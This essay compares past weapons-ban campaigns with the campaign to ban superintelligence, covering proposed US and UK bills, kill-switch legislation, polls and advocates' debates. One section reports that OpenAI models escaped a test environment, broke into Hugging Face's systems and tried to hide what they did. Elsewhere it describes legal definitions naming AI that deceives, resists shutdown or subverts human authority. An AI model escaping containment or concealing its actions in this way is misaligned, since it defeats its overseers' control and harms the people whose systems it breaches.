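Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General had wanted binding rules agreed by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The decision gives the group a text to produce and a date, whereas its previous mandate covered only "elements" of a text. The gain is smaller than it might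 look because those elements already existed.

The original demand for a total ban probably did not prevent a weaker treaty. In 2019, while campaigners were calling for a ban, CCW members still agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. By 2026 the campaigners had accepted that many autonomous weapons would stay legal, and the two powers still refused. Russia objected even to a mandate that mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" without making them binding. So the main obstacle was the two powers' opposition to any binding rule on weapons their armies expect to need, and a more modest opening demand in 2013 would have met the same opposition.

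Campaigners have preferred the UN General Assembly to the CCW since at least 2024, and on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such a vote commits a government to little. But Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as at least open to a binding instrument, well above the third that Rosert and Sauer thought necessary. Rosert and Sauer's case for staying in the CCW is weaker than it was in 2020, especially as the CCW still requires consensus. Austria and Mexico, which helped to steer the landmine talks, are among the seven states that asked for negotiations, but none of the seven is as powerful militarily as the countries that would stay away.

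## The campaign to ban superintelligence and its effect so far

Campaigners against autonomous weapons first demanded a total ban and later accepted that many of the weapons would stay legal. Superintelligence campaigners have instead moved toward demanding a ban. In 2023 they asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and by September 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence outright.

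### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on the dangers of AI, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced a new AI company four months later.

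FLI's next demand, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, had no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree about little else, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty, also signed.

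Not all signatories interpreted the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the statement sets a safety standard that no company can yet meet, which is much easier to support than a prohibition. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

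The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, supplied the detail that the statement lacked. Under its draft treaty of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, less than companies used for the leading models of 2023. Because members could not rely on one another's word, they would track the specialised chips needed for such training. They would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. This is the closest of all the proposals to a total ban among states.

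In March 2026 conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of principles that FLI also promotes. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. It also asks for off switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that let an AI copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown. Lawmakers could take up these narrower demands separately from the ban on superintelligence.

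### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was already looking for ways to slow the industry. In March 2026 his Senate office published *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which presented a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

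Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September. Stan (2026) gives this date in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that afternoon that the proposal still had no number. It later became S. 5493. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates the introduction to 3 September, but a release from Sanders's Senate office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios noted that the full text was not out.

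The definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Bernie Sanders's Senate office published with the announcement, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That arguably included models already on sale, and OpenAI's president said that Astra, the model the company released the same day, might count as artificial general intelligence. As Stan describes the text of 23 September, one test covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a second covers any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of their power.

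The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause all work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, so the pause would stop roughly the work that the 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

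The bill's clause on precursors has drawn the most detailed criticism. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these traits include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites another, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

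Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories build now, and the wording seems to support that. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a narrow medical model would not be covered. The public argument for the bill is about machines smarter than any human, but much of its immediate effect would fall on existing products. Campaigners for the cluster munitions ban also wanted a definition that covered weapons already in service, and they spent two years arguing about it with the governments that owned those weapons. No such debate has yet taken place over the six traits.

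### The British bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the British bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that the bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, which avoids arguments over whether a model is cleverer than people, but a prosecutor would still have to show what a system could do to the state before it did it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting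 precursors. The draft text, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines several dangerous capabilities, including the ability to manipulate people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm.

The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the bill is unlikely to become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members' bills without government backing rarely pass and often serve to raise awareness.

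| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Penalties | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No definition; covers systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None | After six months or more |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | None | On scientific consensus and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Action by other members, in the last resort to disable the offender's hardware | When development no longer risks catastrophe |
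| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | No legal definition | None | On scientific consensus and public acceptance |
| Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 | AI that beats humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison; corporate death penalty | Never, though the pause on advanced AI would end |
| Sobel's bill, 2026 | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities | Fines or prison | No condition reported |

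### Bills that stop short of a ban

Lawmakers tried to regulate frontier AI well before any of them proposed to ban superintelligence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models even if they weren't used in risky ways. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million.

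On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows that the bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has not had a floor debate. The testing programme would focus particularly on systems that run on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and might change themselves to escape control. The bill therefore described superintelligence, as something to test for, a year before Sanders's bill did.

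Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's House office, companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down completely, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so in an emergency. The department would choose from a range of measures, starting with slowing the model down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

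Other draft bills differ mainly over who would make the rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Its full title includes the aim of ending "regulatory interstate chaos", meaning differing state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that outside evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

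### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to a task OpenAI had set them, and that they tried to hide what they were doing. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

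The incident is a possible cause of almost everything that has happened since, so the campaign's own effect is hard to isolate. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days. When Sanders and Casar announced theirs six weeks later, they cited the incident at length, along with later admissions by Anthropic and Meta. In September, a UN scientific panel cited the incident when warning that safeguards were "unravelling".

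The dates help a little, because FLI's statement, MIRI's treaty and the Pro-Human declaration all came before the July incident, as did much of ControlAI's recruiting in Parliament. California Insider reports that just over 100 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign in December 2025, after about a year of work. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome in support of the bill, put the figure at over 125. If anything, recruiting slowed after the first year, so the incident doesn't seem to have brought a rush of new supporters. These lawmakers endorse binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is less than a ban.

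Congress first responded to the incident with a bill for an off switch, which addresses a model that has escaped. A ban on superintelligence would instead limit what companies may build next. The incident probably prompted politicians to act that summer, but some of them had a ban to propose because of the campaign. This is clearest in Britain, where campaigners drafted the bill. The campaign's influence on the American bill is harder to trace, because Sanders had been seeking a moratorium on data centres since March and might have thought of a ban on his own.

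### Whether governments have moved

President Trump has gone back and forth on regulating AI. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026) reports that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would resist a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In October he set up a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they leave the country well placed against China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

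These statements show a small shift on whether AI is dangerous and none on whether to ban anything. The task force and the talk of guardrails also came after the OpenAI incident and around midterm elections in which AI was an issue.

At the UN, several governments went further than Washington. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week of 21 September, when Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of this was a call for a ban, and a government can sign a declaration on human control without stopping any project.

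Three weeks earlier, all members of the G20, the group of large economies, had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Sanders's bill would create such a regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called a ban the wrong approach. But on the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government was already "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The demand for a ban may not have won this concession, because Labour had already promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. A month after the bill was introduced,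 ministers still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The demand has persuaded individual lawmakers, but neither of the two governments where the bills are pending has adopted it. The campaign to ban landmines looked more promising at a similar stage, because Belgium had banned them at home before treaty talks began.

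### What polls show

Campaigners often cite public opinion. FLI released a national US poll with its statement, and Hardin reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Seventy-three per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said at the time that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion, so 64 per cent is a better measure of support for such a ban.

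Even that figure does not measure support for the bill in Congress, because the poll asked about a conditional prohibition and Sanders and Casar propose a permanent one. An organisation campaigning for the prohibition also paid for the poll. The result is still unlikely to be far off, since a 2023 Sentience Institute survey had already found that about six in ten Americans favoured banning AI smarter than humans.

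The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot measure a change precisely, but together they suggest that most Americans favoured some such ban long before the October 2025 statement. The campaign seems to have given politicians a reason to act on an opinion that many voters already held. Both surveys came before the OpenAI incident, so they can't show whether it changed minds. Some of the present hostility to AI also has causes other than superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites a recent poll in which Americans had grown more worried about AI's effect on the environment.

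### A wider coalition with some reluctant members

Support for a ban has widened since 2023. Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same AI conference in September 2026. Fortune reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present course. Bans rarely attract support from inside the industry they would shut down, although these employees were speaking for themselves.

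The coalition is narrower inside Congress. The bill's two sponsors are both on the left, and Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want the ban to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates. That could make it a partisan issue, as the stem cell debate did to cloning. Republicans such as Moran, who have backed an off switch, would then find the ban much harder to support.

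Some safety groups have reservations about the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "a more measured approach is necessary". The group has not opposed the bill or sponsored a rival. It backs the AI Kill Switch Act, as does ControlAI, which wrote the British ban. Sobel also argues for a narrower amendment that would create a British off switch, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

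This disagreement has not led to a split. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban have so far asked for both the ban and weaker measures, whereas supporters of a total ban in the cloning talks refused every version of the partial one. FLI answered the UN speeches in September with a list that began with licensing and liability and asked for a halt only to "the most dangerous capabilities", above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

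### Have narrower bills gained or lost votes?

Neither the Hawley and Blumenthal bill nor the Kill Switch Act appears to have reached the floor, so votes in Congress can't yet show whether demanding a ban helps or hurts. The closest evidence is who supports the bills and when they stalled.

So far there is little reason to think that the demand for a ban has hurt any narrower bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before the Statement on Superintelligence and signed SB 53 a few weeks before it. Hawley's bill had been in committee for almost a year when Sanders announced the ban. Fortune describes a Republican Congress that struggles to agree on much less sweeping rules, and Trump's opposition to robust regulation would be an obstacle to those rules in any case. The ban could have crowded out the Kill Switch Act only if the ban's supporters had withheld their help from the Act, but ControlAI,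 which supports the ban, helped the Act.

There are also faint signs that the proposed ban has helped milder regulation. In the weeks after the ban bill's announcement, Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, published a plan to regulate AI. Both are possible presidential candidates, and the proposed ban may make regulation look moderate. But the OpenAI incident and the coming elections also gave them reasons to act. Anthropic's draft bill is weak evidence too, since the company had already endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

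Casar may soon provide a better test. On 5 November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason quotes, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support.

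The person who made the larger demand has visibly retreated from it, which is the condition under which Cialdini's technique worked. The skinny bill would still be a partial ban, and it was proposed directly after METR's estimate, so even a Republican sponsor would not prove that the larger demand had helped. Every bill now before Congress lapses when the session ends in early January 2027. The Kill Switch Act will then need sponsors again, new or returning, and their number will be the first real evidence of how the autumn's campaign affected the narrower measures.

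## How far the weapons cases apply to frontier AI

Three years before Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence, AI safety advocates were arguing about whether to demand a ban. They used many of the landmine campaigners' arguments, but they also worried about how public campaigning would affect the AI companies and advocates' judgement.

### The advocates' dispute

In 2023 Holly Elmore, founder of the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued for demanding an indefinite worldwide halt to frontier AI development. She thought people could understand and repeat "pause", whereas "align AI" needs explaining. She also argued that the demand puts the burden of proof on companies and makes licensing or outside audits look modest. She pointed to animal welfare, where meat companies make concessions to moderate groups partly because more radical ones might break into their farms.

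Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, preferred a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do most of what is needed to copy itself and keep running without human help. Shah expected wider support for this because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. He accepted that public pressure gets things done, but feared that laboratories would respond with safety work that looked good but did not help. He thought a loud group and a quiet one could work well together only when the right policy is simple, and he did not think the right AI policy was simple.

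Some people thought a pause was good policy but bad politics. One writer pointed to English campaigners against housebuilding, who rarely say they oppose houses. They ask for rules that protect the countryside, and few houses get built. AI campaigners could likewise ask for audits and proof of safety. Critics answered that AI companies are far more powerful than builders, and that governments fear falling behind other countries in AI but not in housebuilding.

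In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, says he spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the subject and notice weak arguments. He argues that campaigners for radical change mostly address people who know little about AI, so their audiences rarely correct them. He adds that this does not show the moderates are right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied that moderates had produced some of the worst forecasts, including one that put human-level AI around 2050. Both points can be true, because expert audiences catch technical mistakes but are less likely to catch an assumption that everyone in their circle shares.

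FLI's Max Tegmark divides the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want a race at all. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 warning about extinction, but Tegmark says no head of a leading American laboratory would sign the 2025 statement. His division fits the companies better than it fits Shlegeris, who is enthusiastic about many radical projects and says his own choice is partly due to specialisation.

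*Press Play To Continue*, written by the AI policy commentator Leicht after the data centre moratorium bill of March 2026, gives the most detailed argument that demanding a halt does harm. Leicht argues that radicals can help only moderates who share their goal, and that the movement for a halt had no such moderates. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced the bill within hours. He also expects groups worried about jobs or electricity to outnumber those worried about extinction, and so to settle for a halt in the United States alone.

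*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the campaign is trying to spread concern about the risk itself, including among lawmakers, and predicts that national security officials would resist a halt in one country and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this requires a movement strong enough to win a halt but too weak to stop officials from delaying it. His warning about the coalition still seems sound. His claim that there were no moderates to help looks weaker now that the AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties and ControlAI's support.

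### Can a law define it?

The earlier campaigns dealt with things that differ from superintelligence in several ways:

| | Landmines | Cloned babies | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existed when campaigners sought a ban | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Identifiable victims | Many | None | Survivors of bombings and tests | None |
| Who could make it | Most armies and many rebel groups | A few countries | Nine countries | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
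| What a breach looks like | A mine in the ground | A birth | A test or a large plant | Possibly an ordinary training run |

In late 2025 Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball mainly objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

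Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a powerful system would not cause particular harms, such as overthrowing the government. He cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that left babies without arms or legs, and said it had harmed a hundred thousand American babies. In fact the FDA had refused to approve it, and most of its roughly ten thousand victims worldwide were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

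Ball replied that regulators check an aircraft's parts against technical standards rather than making the manufacturer prove that it will never crash, and that a system that can do almost anything has no comparable list of parts. He also feared that an agency would refuse useful models because they threatened jobs. But he said that if the public voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, he would not worry much about the outcome. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement of that kind.

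Ball and Tegmark were therefore closer on policy than the debate's title suggests, but they disagreed far more about the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI without regulation at above 90 per cent.

Frontier AI is hard to define, which favours limits over a total ban. A ban would need a dividing line as precise as the one for cluster munitions, which negotiators drew for weapons they could inspect. Licensing is a particularly suitable limit because it requires the company to prove that its system is safe. Campaigns can also present licensing as a prohibition, since Tegmark compares the FDA's rule to a ban on untested medicines.

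### Who wants it, and who can build it

States joined the landmine ban mostly when they could do without mines. Governments expect far more from AI than from mines, commercially and militarily, which would normally favour limits over a total ban. Ball called AI development a national security priority and thought that slowing down while others did not would be very damaging.

Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with AI they control. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a suicide race. A weapon that would overthrow its owner has no military value. He said that Elon Musk had told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China in place of the Communist Party, and that China introduced its first AI rules within a month. This is weak evidence, because the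 story is second-hand and China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in force in 2022, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

If governments accepted the argument, superintelligence would resemble reproductive cloning, which almost no state wanted. The harder task would then be agreeing on how to treat the research that leads to it, which is also where the cloning talks broke down. AI systems that speed up research are valuable in themselves and, according to campaigners, are also a step towards superintelligence. This favours banning superintelligence itself but only limiting the research. Advocates of a total cloning ban thought such a division could not be enforced, and MIRI makes a similar argument for outlawing some AI research.

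Either strategy is easier because there are few builders. Unlike a cheap mine, a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips to make, so campaigners want to control the few companies that design and make the chips, and the large data centres that use them. Leicht agrees that nobody can yet build such a system "in a cave with a box of scraps", but he argues that this counts against a halt. Democracies now control most of the supply chain, he says, and a halt would push developers towards methods that need less hardware and are harder for governments to track.

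Control over chips also weakens with time. The security researcher Muhammad Amir notes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that within a year of the United States tightening its controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that the controls leaked, but not that China could quickly make enough chips to match the American companies.

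### Seeing a breach

The ban on intermediate-range missiles was easier to check than a limit would have been. A ban on superintelligence has this advantage only if inspectors can recognise what it forbids. A data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what its chips are doing. In a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the researcher Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

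A ban on very large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors could count chips and ask what each group was for, but it would also stop much harmless work. A ban on systems with certain capabilities would cost the economy less, but inspectors would have to test models that companies and governments want to keep secret. Amir doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept a halt it could not verify. He prefers rules that benefit each country even if its rival cheats, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. Those rules are worth having, but they would do little about a laboratory that loses control of its own system.

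### No victims, and no second chance

Landmine campaigners could point to people who had lost legs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 poll, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points campaigners to Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, which tested which AI harms make people willing to act.

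The lack of victims makes it hard to copy the landmine campaign's use of shame. The campaign against blinding lasers, which relied on experts, is a better model. Organisers can also look for people AI is already hurting, such as workers who have lost jobs or women in faked sexual images, but those people may want different laws.

Governments have less to give up by banning a technology that doesn't exist yet, because they have no stockpiles of it and no armies trained to use it. This helps the case for a ban, but officials can also call it premature.

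Timing also weakens the case for asking for limits first. Governments took 17 years to get from the 1980 rules on mines to a ban, and 33 to get from the partial nuclear test ban to the comprehensive one. Many people died during those delays, but a late ban could still save others. Tegmark argued that societies learned to regulate cars from accidents, but that superintelligence is too dangerous to allow even one mistake. Ball expects safety standards to develop over a decade or more, from experience of actual harms. Waiting for those harms would be too late if Tegmark is right about the danger, but if Ball is right, early rules would lock in mistaken guesses about a technology that nobody has seen.

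### A ban without the main builders

A country that gives up mines prevents injuries on its own land even if the United States keeps its mines. Giving up superintelligence would not protect a country from systems built elsewhere if, as MIRI believes, one uncontrolled system anywhere could kill everyone.

A simple model with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that five armies each cause a fifth of all mine injuries, and that five AI developers each have an even chance of building an uncontrollable superintelligence over some period. If *n* developers stay outside a ban and each has a chance *h* of building one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

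| Number of the five that stop | Mine injuries prevented | Chance that somebody still builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

If five armies use a weapon equally, the first to stop prevents a fifth of the injuries, but the first of five AI developers to stop barely changes the chance that someone builds superintelligence if each is likely to succeed. If each developer's chance of success, *h*, is only 5 per cent, the overall chance falls from about 23 to 19 per cent when one stops, a cut of nearly a fifth. So the more certain campaigners are that superintelligence is close, the less they can expect from a ban that only some developers join.

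The model also assumes that the remaining developers carry on as before. They might speed up if they inherited the chips, money and engineers, as Leicht expects, or slow down if they had been copying the leader. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Even a few years' delay could be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems.

Like the nuclear weapons ban, a treaty among a hundred countries that aren't building frontier AI could work only by changing minds in countries outside it. A ban in the United States alone would stop several of the leading companies, but probably not the Chinese ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country as "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". The Sanders-Casar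 bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect without them.

Campaigners reply that other countries would want to join. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), written for ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody would win. But this example helps the other side more, because North Korea built the weapons in defiance of international law, and with superintelligence the danger begins when somebody builds it.

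The campaigners' better reply is that a few powerful countries could enforce a ban on the rest. No landmine treaty could have cut off the materials for mines, but the United States, China and the chip-making countries could deny a holdout the hardware. Scher also discusses sanctions and, for serious violators, destroying the infrastructure. Such enforcement answers Leicht's worry that a single country outside the treaty could become a haven for AI developers. But it would work only if the United States and China both agreed and trusted each other's inspectors, and inspection was one of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan.

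### The choices an advocate faces

The blinding laser ban succeeded partly because it left alone every laser that powerful armies relied on. The Sanders and Casar bill does nearly the opposite, since its clause on precursors seems to cover current models. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be narrower. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a temporary one as part of a wider law. Its drafters will have to define recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the Sanders and Casar bill uses the term once without defining it. That bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a vague term could send someone to prison.

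Ball noted that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. Tegmark answered that humans were always involved. A law could use that distinction, but it would have to specify how much the humans must do.

A conditional ban would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Marcus recommends wording by FLI's Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could develop more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they could control them. Shah's conditional pause is similar, but the main difference is that it would let development continue until a test showed danger.

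A conference of willing countries would probably lack the countries that matter most, and in a forum that requires consensus, the United States or China could block any agreement. The closest precedents for an agreement among the countries building frontier AI are the Soviet-American missile treaties, which the two sides negotiated directly. Other countries could still draft standards and inspection methods for the United States and China to adopt, a role Amir suggests for countries such as Australia. For now, advocates in the United States have more to gain from persuading their own government to open direct talks than from collecting signatures from countries with no frontier laboratories.

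*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that modest demands gained nothing, since the AI companies fought even California's SB 1047. But California enacted SB 53 a year later. Leicht would build on such laws, first with transparency rules, then with independent audits, and then with narrow interventions once the audits find problems. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. A conditional pause would settle this question, which Leicht's plan leaves open. Advocates could ask for audits now, with a legal duty to stop when a model fails them, while still arguing for a ban. PauseAI already lists lesser measures beside its main proposal, including a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, and warns that a badly designed pause can backfire.

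The cloning talks are the main reason not to hold out for a total ban. If a weaker bill would make a dangerous practice look acceptable, campaigners can ask for a clause making clear that the bill does not endorse what it leaves legal. Germany and France offered such a clause in 2002, and their opponents were wrong to refuse it if they mainly wanted to prevent cloned babies.

Groups can divide the labour by making different demands, as long as none of them sabotages the others. Shlegeris's specialisation is one example, and ControlAI's direct briefing of lawmakers is another. Alfour, who designed the ControlAI programme, says in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most policymakers had never heard the argument about extinction, and that other groups worried too much about seeming respectable. The number of British lawmakers who have since backed ControlAI gives his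 view some support.

Moderates also need enough distance from the radicals to be a credible alternative, especially after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026. PauseAI, where the suspect had posted messages, immediately condemned the attack.

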